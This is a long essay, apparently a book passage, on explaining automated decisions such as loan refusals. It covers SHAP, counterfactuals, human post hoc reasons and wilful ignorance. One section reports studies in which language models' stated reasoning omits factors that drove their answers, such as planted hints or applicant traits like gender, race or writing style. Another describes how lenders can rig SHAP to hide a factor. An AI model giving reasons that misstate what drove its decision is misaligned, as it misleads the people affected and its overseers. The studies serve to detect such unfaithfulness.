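SHAP normally explains a prediction, but the applicant asked about a decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows that a feature can have a high SHAP value without affecting the decision. In one example, three features have SHAP values of 6, 6 and 10, but the feature with 10 makes no difference to the decision because the score clears the threshold without it. The loan case is similar if the threshold is 15%. The applicant's short history still has a SHAP value of 6 compared with an applicant who has neither feature, but the lender would have refused her even with a longer history, because the prediction would still have been 18%.

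Applying SHAP to the decision itself, with a refusal counting as 1 and an approval as 0, does not show the applicant whether she needed to change one feature or both to get the loan. At the 20% threshold, the refusal appears only once both card use and short history have switched, so each gets a weight of one half, and changing either one would have got her the loan. At a 12% threshold, the refusal appears as soon as either switches, so each again gets one half, but she would have needed to change both.

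Counterfactual search can. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different, for example that an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define such an explanation as a set of features that changes the decision when the software replaces all of them, but not when it replaces only some of them. Their search goes like this:

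1. Somebody chooses a replacement value for each feature, such as the population average.
2. The software replaces one feature at a time and runs the model on each result.
3. If the decision stays the same, it adds further replacements, beginning with the combination that has moved the score furthest.
4. When the decision changes, it drops any replacement that turns out to be unnecessary and stores what is left.
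5. It goes on looking for other sets until it runs out of combinations or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

With the 20% threshold, the search finds card use alone and then history alone. With the 12% threshold, it finds only the pair. The but-for test gives these same results when it is extended to combinations.

The search also requires choices, such as which value to substitute for the applicant's own. Replacing income with the population average may be fine for a manager who wants to understand a refusal, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that values typical of similar people whom the lender approved would be more useful to an applicant who wants advice. They also let the user assign a penalty to each change, because it doesn't help a man to be told that he would not be at high risk of a heart attack if he were a woman. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people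 several counterfactuals instead of only the closest.

### How much an explanation rules out

A second lender's model could also predict 10% for applicants with neither feature and 26% for those with both, but predict 25% for high card use alone and 21% for a short history alone, where the original model predicts 18% and 14%. Its SHAP values, against an applicant with neither feature, would again be 10 and 6. At this lender, removing either feature alone would not get the applicant below 20%. If she knew only her prediction and the SHAP values, she could not tell which lender had refused her.

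Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this kind of problem into a general theory. They suppose that the recipient knows only that the model *f* belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees. (A decision tree reaches its prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, and its depth is the length of the longest chain.) Learning the prediction for the applicant $x_0$ narrows the class, and learning the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ may narrow it further:

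$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

Now draw a random sample *S* of other people. The explanation is informative if

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0,$$

which means that, with some probability, the explanation makes at least one pattern of predictions for those people impossible that was possible before. This is a very low bar, since an explanation that restricted the model only in a tiny region around the applicant would clear it. The common methods nevertheless fail when the class has no limit on complexity:

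| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the prediction at the applicant's record, which is closely related to LIME | All differentiable models, even with a cap on the slope | Models whose slope has a cap and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| A rule that covers similar cases, called an anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
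| Some counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Trees of unlimited depth and all continuous models | Trees with a known maximum depth, or models whose output cannot change quickly if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
| The closest counterfactual | None of these classes | All of these classes |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that, apart from the overall average, SHAP uses only predictions for records that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant's. With continuous features, a random sample of other people almost surely contains no such record. A deep enough tree can therefore give those people any predictions and still produce the applicant's SHAP values. So can a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, if those contributions can be arbitrarily complicated. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the argument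 holds for any finite number of them.

The closest counterfactual reveals more about the model because no smaller change to the applicant's details would have changed the decision, so it describes the model's output across a region around the applicant. In practice, the programs that search for counterfactuals cannot guarantee that they have found the closest one.

None of this makes the result of a re-run false, however complicated the model is. But the applicant cannot safely conclude from that result that a slightly smaller reduction in card use would also have been enough, or that the same reduction would work next year, when other facts about her have changed.

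The theorems also cover only what someone can conclude with certainty when they know nothing about the model except its class. The lender's analysts usually know more, and Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future work. They accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and they think a good explanation must be informative, but that being informative isn't enough. They suggest giving people further information with the explanation, such as how complex the model is or how stable its output is near their case. The lender could test stability by running the model on many slightly altered versions of the applicant's record.

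### Choosing the method, or the model, to get the reason

For the same refusal, LIME gave card use 10 or 12 points, SHAP gave it 10 or 1, and counterfactual search found that changing either feature alone would have reversed the decision. Günther and colleagues review earlier studies which found that different methods tend to give widely different results, and that the results also depend on each method's settings. They also cite work showing that developers can build models that always come with harmless-looking explanations, that dishonest providers can manipulate explanations, and that outsiders struggle to detect this afterwards.

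One way to manipulate SHAP is to change the model's predictions for records that no real person has, which SHAP can create by mixing features from different people. Suppose that every real applicant had either both high card use and a short history or neither. The lender could then change the predictions for the two mixed records without changing any real applicant's prediction. If it set them to 10% for high card use alone and 26% for a short history alone, then, measured against an applicant with neither feature, the SHAP value of card use would fall from 10 to 0 and that of short history would rise from 6 to 16. This would help a lender that did not want to disclose card use as a factor. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this for two features that always have equal values.

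The altered model does use only account history, so its explanation is in a sense faithful. But the two models give different reasons, and no data on real applicants could show that one is more accurate, so an honest lender could end up with either. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) illustrates how accurate models can differ in their explanations, using 10,000 credit scores simulated from a known formula. Five kinds of model predicted the scores with low error. The SHAP value for the number of credit inquiries ranged from 35.6 to 41.8, against a true value of 37.5. All five models ranked inquiries first and length of history second, and only the two least important features changed places. Li expects larger differences where the true relationship is more complicated. That is plausible, but this example is fairly reassuring about the main reason.

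Correlated features can also change the SHAP ranking. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) point out in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?* that if developers add features that depend on a protected characteristic, such as race, the characteristic itself can rank lower and look less important than it is.

### What counsellors did with SHAP

Even a perfectly calculated explanation might not help the person making the decision. Wan and colleagues ran a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors judge whether newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work for a year or more. A model with 95 features rated each person's risk as low, medium or high. Counsellors at three job centres saw only the rating and the risk score, while those at three others also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest. Counsellors could keep the rating or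 replace it, and the researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that tended to give college-educated people a higher risk, whereas counsellors who had not seen SHAP tended to revise such people's ratings downwards. Among 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high-risk, showing counsellors SHAP lowered the accuracy of the final ratings by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the features it listed, and by a further 10.4 points when it was. Most of the further loss came from cases in which counsellors overrode the model. The researchers think that the disagreement over education drew counsellors' attention to that feature and away from the others.

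The researchers randomised six job centres rather than the 156 individual counsellors, so differences between the centres may account for part of the result. The interpretation also depends on whether the staff or the model was right. Where staff have information that the model lacks, an explanation that makes them notice a conflict could improve their decisions, as Wan and colleagues accept.

In their 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues found that counsellors were more confident in an assessment when the SHAP list matched what they already believed. Wan and colleagues also warned that a counsellor who sees "aged over 56" on the list may conclude that age keeps people out of work, although the list shows only that age raised the model's output.

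### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for organisations to stop using post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and to use models that people can read instead. Günther and colleagues quote her objection that such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Even Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A readable model for the loan case might start at 10%, then add 8 points for high card use, 4 for a short history, and another 4 if both apply. Anyone could check the applicant's 26% by adding these numbers.

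In credit, readable models may predict only slightly less well than opaque ones, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Li describes logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability) and decision trees as competitive and widely used for credit scoring. The elaborate credit model mentioned earlier caught six more defaults than a standard one and declined four fewer good applicants. At the lender's cost ratio, that is worth 28 units, or the cost of seven defaults in 6,517 decisions. A lender might well give that up for a model its managers could read. For photographs or free text, the loss of accuracy is likely to be much larger. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also note that replacing an opaque system may not be possible when it combines several models.

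People may also make worse decisions with readable models. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a study at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's staff decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they received recommendations from a readable formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the rest, they received recommendations from an opaque model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Staff overruled the readable formula more often. Interviews suggested that when it produced a surprising number, they made up a story to explain it and then changed the number. Where the two models were about equally good, the extra overruling led to more empty shelves and lower sales and revenue.

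The study does not isolate the effect of readability, because staff also knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, which the researchers think increased their trust in it. A readable model may still be a reasonable choice for a lender, even if staff overrule it more often. Following a good opaque model helps a shop allocator sell more handbags, but a loan officer may have to explain a refusal to the applicant. The lender could use a readable model and separately limit or monitor its officers' overrides.

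### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can produce a decision and a fluent explanation together. Many now write long reasoning before they answer. A lender could give such a model the applicant's file and receive a refusal with a paragraph about her short account history. Nothing guarantees that the paragraph describes what actually led to the refusal, even though it looks like a loan officer's notes.

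*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues planted a suggestion of a wrong answer in the question, or changed the order of multiple-choice options. These changes influenced the models' answers, but their stated reasoning did not mention them. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, interfered with the reasoning by inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after that, the reasoning was probably unnecessary. This is another but-for test, so pre-emption is a problem here too. A model might have relied on its reasoning even if it could have reached the same answer another way.

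*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions but arguing for it differently each time. It found that models which reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that reached a similar conclusion for three reasoning models from around the start of 2025. That study tested only one kind of planted hint on one set of exam questions, and newer models may behave differently. *Lie to Me* also reports evidence that faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model, so a good result on exam questions is weak evidence of faithfulness on loan files.

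*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) comes closest to the lender's situation. It tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, searching automatically for features that affected the decisions but did not appear in the models' stated reasons. The search found known biases, including gender and race, and others that earlier manual analysis had missed, such as Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the applicant's writing.

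A lender can test the reasons it gets. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If the decisive factor was the applicant's short history, the lender gives her a long one and runs the model again, preferably many times, because a language model's answers to the same question may vary between runs. *Position* adds that developers could train models to pass this test.

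The reasons could pass that test and still be incomplete. If the language model behaved like the lender's original model, a longer history would get her the loan, so the stated reason would pass even though it left out her card use, which mattered just as much. To find omissions, the lender also has to vary factors missing from the reasoning, including how formally she writes.

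## Reasons supplied after the fact

People can also give fluent reasons that had nothing to do with a decision. Take again the loan officer who declined the applicant at 26% without opening her file, and so missed the letter about her other new loan. The model had no field for that letter. A month later she asks him why he declined her, and he reads the file for the first time. He might give any of these replies:

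- "I declined you because of the other loan you had just taken out."
- "I think it was your other loan, but I would have to check."
- "I declined you because your predicted risk was 26%. I have since read your file, and your other loan would have been a good reason too."

Post hoc justification means presenting reasons found after a decision as if they had produced it. The reply that starts with the 26% avoids this, because the officer tells her what he acted on and then offers a justification that he presents as one. The other two replies are harder to classify, because officers who handle many applications do forget which files they read.

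A useful test is whether the speaker would withdraw the reason on learning that it played no part. Suppose a manager uses a log to prove to the officer that he opened the file only after he had declined her. If he had said "I think it was your other loan", he would presumably now drop that reason, and his reply was an honest but mistaken reconstruction. The flat statement was an error if he says that he misremembered and wants to correct the letter, but post hoc justification if he says that the other loan is a good reason and the letter can stand. In the reply that starts with the 26%, he has nothing to withdraw, since he never said that the loan had played a part.

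If he knew, when he wrote to her, that he had not opened the file in time, he was also lying. But post hoc justification is often not a lie, because the speaker looks for a reason that sounds right without ever asking himself whether it played a part in the decision.

"Played no part" is stricter than "made no difference". An officer who read the letter and declined because of it should still give that reason, even if the 26% would have stopped the application anyway. The test is also about the speaker's honesty, but an honest error leaves an applicant just as misinformed as a lie. Applying the test requires some evidence of what the officer looked at.

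### A bank that hid the screen

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) provides the best evidence of how this happens at work. The researchers studied three companies whose managers had handed a decision over to a machine learning system. In each, the staff who used to make the decision could no longer easily overrule the result, but still had to explain it. Each researcher had studied one company separately before they compared their material.

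| Company | Who explained to whom | Period | Days observed | Interviews and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank, about 135,000 employees | Loan consultants to customers | January 2019 to January 2025 | About 31 | 70 |
| Seed company, about 3,000 employees | Seed sorters to supply chain managers | March 2021 to April 2023 | About 170 | 23 |
| Consumer goods firm, over 200,000 employees | Recruiters to senior managers | October 2018 to April 2022 | About 180 | 46 |

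(For the consumer goods firm, the paper also gives a breakdown of 35 recruiters and 21 senior managers, which adds up to 56.)

Before 2017, the bank's consultants could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate, and they usually gave a concrete reason for a refusal, such as existing debt. Then the bank told them to enter the customer's data and click on "make a decision". If the system refused the loan, it also produced a page of bullet points with approximate reasons, which consultants often could not understand. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts, whom the system had refused because of an "unstable financial situation".

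Many consultants did not turn the screen towards the customer and gave their own reasons instead. If the page cited a low income but the consultant thought the income was high, they might blame a new income threshold or a bad credit history, because these had been common causes of refusal. One consultant found it convenient to say that inflation or the currency market had led to new thresholds, and asked, "How should the customer know?" The same consultant noted that one can always say such a threshold protects the customer from too much debt.

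Mayer and colleagues call this masking: hiding the system's output and emphasising one's own expertise. The consultants did it partly because the page puzzled them, but mostly because they feared looking unnecessary. Customers had always come to them as experts, and the consultants worried about their jobs if all they did was type in data and read out the result, which customers could do at home.

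By this test, a consultant who made up an income threshold was not making an honest mistake, since the system's own reasons were on the screen. Blaming the customer's credit history is less clear, because a consultant might have sincerely guessed that it was the cause. But in one case the researchers observed, the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant kept insisting that there must be an entry he did not know about. A consultant who was only guessing could have said so then.

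Reading the page aloud would not have guaranteed a true explanation either, because the page was only an approximation. An honest consultant could still have said that the system had refused the loan, with "unstable financial situation" as the stated reason, and admitted not knowing what that meant. This would have been embarrassing, but it would not have sent anyone looking for an entry that may not exist.

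Customers noticed that something was wrong. The man with no debts looked puzzled and said, "Mhm, okay, weird." Others assumed that the consultant knew best, or thought about trying another bank. Customers rarely complained, and most apply for a loan only once in several years, so the consultants learned little about how customers took their explanations. When the research team last visited, in 2025, the consultants were largely still masking, but senior managers had begun to worry about it. The bank's business depends on customers valuing a personal consultant, and a bank manager feared that they would see no value in one and go straight to a digital bank.

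### What the seed sorters and recruiters did

Seed sorters at the second company used to judge seeds by eye and by hand. From 2017 the company developed machines that used machine learning on x-ray and other images. The machines sorted the seeds immediately, so nobody could reverse the decision. At first the sorters masked too. When the machine rejected a batch, they found a visible defect in the seeds and told the supply chain managers that the problem was colour or size. One sorter admitted to doing this "even if that was not the reason from the model".

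But the sorters met the same managers every week, and the managers soon complained that "colour" did not help them decide which country should get a batch. The sorters began to study the machine's images, noticed patterns that seemed to go with slow or uneven growth, and ran small studies comparing the images with results in the field. They then explained the patterns to managers in their meetings. Mayer and colleagues call this enhancing, or adding new expertise to the system's output.

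Comparing images with harvests was a large improvement, but it mostly showed what a pattern meant for the seeds. It did not show that the machine rejected a batch because of that pattern, just as data on borrowers does not show why a lender's software refused one of them. The managers mainly needed to know about the seeds when choosing a destination, so this gap may not have mattered there. It would matter more when they used the sorters' explanations to turn down buyers' complaints and refuse refunds.

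Recruiters at the consumer goods firm had the opposite problem from the bank's consultants. Senior managers often rejected their candidates, believing they knew better who would do well in the business. From 2018, a system scored candidates on personality traits, and recruiters filtered out those below a threshold without seeing a CV. The recruiters welcomed the system because managers would find a number harder to dismiss than a recruiter's opinion. They displayed the scores and word clouds of traits as prominently as they could in their presentations, which Mayer and colleagues call showcasing. Yet one recruiter had "no clue" why the system had chosen the traits in the word cloud, or whether they were the candidate's strongest or weakest.

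The managers were impressed until they tried to use the numbers. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, and on hearing that it was low, asked why. So the recruiters spent four months with the developers designing an automatic report. They wrote the description that went with each score, chose the groups of high- and low-performing employees to compare candidates with, and had the report match weak traits to interview questions. This was calibrating, which means adjusting the output by technical means so that it seems to need no interpreter. Managers came to like the report. One doubted a candidate's motivation but defended hiring her, partly because her score was the highest.

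Masking presents a machine's decision as a person's reasoning, while calibrating makes people's choices look like measurement. A manager who reads that a candidate "underperforms" on openness cannot tell that a recruiter chose the comparison group. Even if everything in the report is accurate, it could give the manager a false idea of where its contents came from.

Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain how experts keep their authority, so they judged explanations by whether the audience understood and accepted them. Enhancing did best on that measure and masking did worst. An explanation can do well on it without being true, and none of the four practices required anyone to find out what had made the difference to a decision. The study shows that inventing reasons was common among the consultants, but not what share of refusals this affected, because it did not count how often they did it.

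### Adding meaning to crime predictions

In the Dutch police, part of the intelligence officers' job was to invent reasons after the fact. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes a system that predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely. Waardenburg observed the intelligence officers at one police station for 565 hours between October 2016 and April 2019, and conducted 33 formal interviews. She also published the research with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

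The system showed its predictions as coloured squares on a map. Evaluators recommended that intelligence officers explain to police managers why each crime was likely. The data scientists agreed, but did not think the officers needed to know how the model had reached its prediction. One data scientist suggested that, for a burglary prediction, an officer might add that the area had a narcotics problem, so perhaps the burglars were addicts, and that perhaps the houses had bad locks.

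At first the officers just listed the predictions, and the managers ignored the lists because they were long and gave no causes. The officers then asked the data scientists for the reasons behind each prediction. The data scientists gave them a general list of the model's variables and explained that the algorithm did not easily show why it had made a particular prediction. Waardenburg calls this boundary impassable, which seems too strong. The model was a logistic regression with 47 predictive variables, so the data scientists could probably have listed the variables with the largest products of weight and value for each prediction, as Kim and Routledge propose for loans. One officer asked for almost exactly this, saying even a top three would be something.

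Without it, the officers searched police files for facts that fitted the predictions. They noted that a square was near a rehabilitation centre for former convicts, or that its houses had outdated locks, and sometimes added a suspect who had been active there before. They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, cutting the average from 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, and the managers were much happier.

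These additions could do harm. A wrong reason can lead the police to the wrong response. As one officer pointed out, if a prediction is based on past burglaries, the police should patrol the area, but if it is based on the residents' wealth, they should warn people to improve their locks. Naming suspects is more serious. The developers had kept data about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the officers then linked individuals to a prediction made without data about them.

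The officers eventually stopped relying on the model. They used a simple Excel tool to display past crime patterns, formed their own view and presented it on a single slide without naming a source. The head of their department said they should keep these choices from police management, and the managers never noticed the change. The managers had earlier credited the model with much of a 47% fall in burglaries, while the officers were already rewriting its predictions. Waardenburg adds that burglaries may have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. A police manager who sincerely said "we patrolled there because the system predicted burglaries" could therefore have been wrong about both what the system predicted and why the patrols went there.

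### Whether people gave truer reasons before

Organisations did not always give honest reasons before software took over their decisions. Jemielniak argues in *The Optimization Trap* that AI often makes organisations less rational, partly because it discourages people from questioning their own premises. Przegalinska replies in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgement. At the German bank, one consultant said that over the years "you get a feeling for what works". Customers were told that their debts were the reason for a decision, but the consultant's feeling may also have influenced it.

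Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

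Another of their experiments is closer to a job interview. Students watched one of two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent and was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms, though these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made the features seem irritating. An interviewer who turns down a candidate over "communication skills" could be making the same mistake.

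Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking inward. In another study, students said that a passage had added to the emotional effect of a story. Removing the passage made no detectable difference, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect as those who had read it reported. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people report their reasons correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and incorrectly when it is neither. A loan officer would then correctly report that a bankruptcy in the file affected the decision, but would be unreliable about whether the score or the applicant's manner had made the difference.

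They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts their pessimism with the view of Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other data. A loan officer's account is probably best treated the same way, as evidence to check against the log.

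In the original study of choice blindness, people looked at 15 pairs of female faces and chose the more attractive in each. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three cases used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and some people explained their choice by citing features found only in the face they had rejected. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

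*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compares the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave for swapped ones. The reasons did not differ significantly in certainty, detail, emotion or complexity. This should worry anyone who reviews decisions by reading the stated reasons, because a sincere and detailed account may explain a choice the person never made. It doesn't prove that people also invent the reasons for their real choices, since someone might describe a real choice accurately and improvise equally well about a false one. The finding may also apply less to organisational decisions, because refusing a loan after reading a file is more memorable than choosing between two strangers' faces.

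### Organisations that decide first

Group decisions add further difficulties. In 1972 Cohen, March and Olsen proposed the garbage can model of choice in organisations whose preferences are unclear, whose methods nobody fully understands and whose decision-makers change often. In such organisations, problems and solutions become attached in ways that are hard to predict. A lender might buy a scoring system because a supplier offered one while there was money left in the budget. Somebody might later connect the system with the problem of defaults, and within a few years everybody might say that the lender bought it to reduce them.

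Jemielniak draws on this model to argue that organisations often discover what they want only after they have acted, and that this is normal in complex institutions rather than a failure of reason. Przegalinska answers that the model also fits organisations that make bad decisions for political or biased reasons. Both could be right about the same purchase, which might be a sensible way to learn and also a favour to a friendly supplier.

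A purpose that people discover after a decision can be a reason for later decisions, but not for the original one. A lender may truthfully say that it keeps a system because the system reduces defaults, even though it didn't buy the system for that reason. A manager can often tell whether a reason explains the purchase by asking when anyone first mentioned it. If that was two years after the purchase, it cannot be why the lender bought the system.

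### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers infer from this evidence that critics demand too much explanation from software. Zerilli and several co-authors argue that people cannot fully and accurately explain what caused their decisions either, and often invent reasons without knowing it. Cameron Buckner uses the choice blindness experiments to make a similar case about neural networks. They argue that if a judge or doctor is allowed to give plausible reasons after the fact, it is unfair to demand a complete causal account of a model's output, and the kind of reasons people give should be enough.

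The evidence shows that human explanations deserve less trust than they usually get, but one could equally conclude that organisations should check people's reasons more carefully. The comparison also leaves out how much easier it is to get evidence about a model. A lender can re-run its model with low card use and see whether the refusal disappears, but it cannot make an officer forget an application and decide it again. It is therefore fair to ask for more evidence about a model than about a person.

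Another reply is that people who state reasons are then bound by them. An officer who says she declined an applicant over a short account history will look inconsistent to her colleagues if she approves a similar applicant the next day. She therefore has a motive to act on that reason in future, and a reason that was false about the first decision may become true of later ones. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Explanation software has no such effect on the model it describes. If SHAP lists card use as the main factor, the model does not start to rely on card use more.

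Some evidence suggests that the reasons people state continue to influence them. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people come to like the swapped option more within seconds. In other experiments, participants who chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they had defended by mistake. Strandberg and colleagues tricked people into defending the opposite of their own view on a policy, and some still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

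This is weak vindication, though, because the participants became consistent with something that had been false. An officer who makes up a bad reason may go on to apply it to everyone. Later consistency also doesn't help an applicant who has already been refused and given a false reason.

Defenders of the reply add that if people were usually wrong about their reasons, others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, and this seldom happens. But the rarity of such accusations is weak evidence that people are usually right. The German bank's customers hardly ever objected to reasons that did not fit their finances, because they deferred to an expert they would probably not meet again.

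For an organisation, the reply mostly fails, because the person who states the reason often does not control the next decision. A consultant who tells a customer about an income threshold may feel committed to it, but the system will not apply it to the next customer, and a colleague may be telling someone else about credit histories. Regular criticism changed what the seed sorters said about the seeds, but not how the machine sorted them. The police intelligence officers controlled their own recommendations, so stated reasons could have bound them. But their slides named a problem, such as disorder linked to alcohol or drugs, without giving the data and tools behind the advice, so managers had little basis for checking whether the officers were consistent.

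A lender could deliberately bind itself to the reasons in its letters by comparing them with its later decisions and correcting one or the other. Suppose it writes, "We decline people with short account histories," but it approved the applicant's colleague, who has a short history and low card use, at a predicted default risk of 14%. To keep its word, it would have to refuse everyone like the colleague. Lending to 100 such people costs it about 56 units in defaults, and refusing them would cost 86 in lost customers, so honouring the carelessly worded reason would cost 30 units. If it wrote instead that it declines people with both high card use and a short history, its decisions would already match its letters, at least until it changed the model or the threshold.

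## Why an organisation may prefer not to know its reasons

A lender's managers may prefer not to re-run a model even when doing so costs almost nothing. Suppose they suspect that the model uses a feature that stands in for ethnic origin, and that this feature led to the refusal of 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 26%. By the lender's usual cost formula, lending to these applicants would cost 30 units more than refusing them. If a re-run confirmed the suspicion, the managers would feel bound to approve them despite the extra cost. If nobody does the re-run, the lender avoids that cost, and a manager can truthfully say that nobody there knows why the applicants were refused.

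This is wilful ignorance, which means avoiding easily available information because having it would make it harder to go on as before. The German bank's consultants hid the screen from customers but knew what was on it, whereas a wilfully ignorant manager would never look at it.

Opacity is partly a choice. Complex models are hard to understand, but an organisation chooses whether to use one and how closely to examine it. Opacity can also have benefits, because a complex model may predict better and applicants could exploit a full explanation.

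### Loan officers who skipped the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether a financial stake makes people avoid explanations. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their answers could decide what happened to real $10,000 loans. Each considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. Under the registered plan (Chan, 2025, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*), they could accept the AI's recommendation and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. The plan was for 2,500 participants, half of them with a bonus that depended on repayment. According to Altiorem's digest of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, that bonus was $1.00 if the loan was repaid, and the other participants received a fixed $0.50.

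Chan also varied what an explanation might reveal. Chan hinted to some participants that the AI might use financial factors, and to others that it might use demographic ones. For some, the two borrowers differed in race and gender, while for others Chan replaced these details with odd or even phone numbers. The fullest explanation used SHAP to show how much the borrower's finances, race and gender had each contributed to the high-risk rating.

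According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they avoided explanations more often than the others by about 10 percentage points (8.8 according to Altiorem). This gap faded when Chan described the explanation as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics.

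That last result is the best evidence that the ignorance was wilful. The gap almost vanished when the explanation mentioned phone numbers, although such an explanation would not help participants pick a good borrower either. So participants with a stake in repayment are unlikely to have skipped explanations about race just because these would not help them choose.

Viewing an explanation could also reduce profit. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, which meant overriding the recommendation that maximised profit. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for this shift.

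For one cent per dollar, other participants could reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. Altiorem reports that they took away 13.3% of the earnings of participants paid for repayment, and that the penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. Rejected applicants can seldom impose such a penalty, because they don't know that the lender could have checked but didn't.

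The stakes in this experiment were a dollar or less, and the participants would never meet the borrowers. A bank has far more money at stake, which should strengthen the temptation, but its managers also worry about regulators. The experiment shows that the temptation exists, but it is hard to say from this how often people in a bank give in to it.

People may also neglect explanations because they misjudge their value. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants to predict whether a past borrower had repaid. The AI had rated the borrower as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent that time earning a professional certificate.

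This should have made the explanation more valuable, but the amount participants would pay for it fell by 25.6%. If the gap was behind the rating, a participant now knew to discount the rating, and if something else was behind it, the rating might still be right. When Chan took participants through this reasoning, the amount they would pay rose by 23.7%.

A loan officer who knows that the applicant has a long account history abroad could easily make the mistake of skipping the explanation because he feels he already knows enough. A lender whose officers rarely open the explanations therefore shouldn't conclude that the explanations are useless.

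### Whose interests secrecy serves

A lender can also withhold from the public information that its own staff have. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts for someone else, the principal, but has different interests and knows things the principal cannot check. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats the public as the principal and the organisations that design or use decision software as its agents.

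This is natural for a government agency but less so for a private lender, which works for its owners. Cofone and Strandburg reply that private firms also have duties to the public, for example under laws against discrimination, though they accept that people disagree about how far these duties go. Much of their argument holds even if one rejects the label, because applicants bear some of the harm from the lender's choices and cannot see those choices.

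Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system or competitors would copy it. New York City's school officials give both reasons for not telling parents how an algorithm and random numbers assign children to schools. Either reason may be sincere, but an organisation hiding a careless or biased model would give the same reasons, because it could not admit its real one. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want outsiders to test these claims before accepting them.

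In their account, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four things are true:

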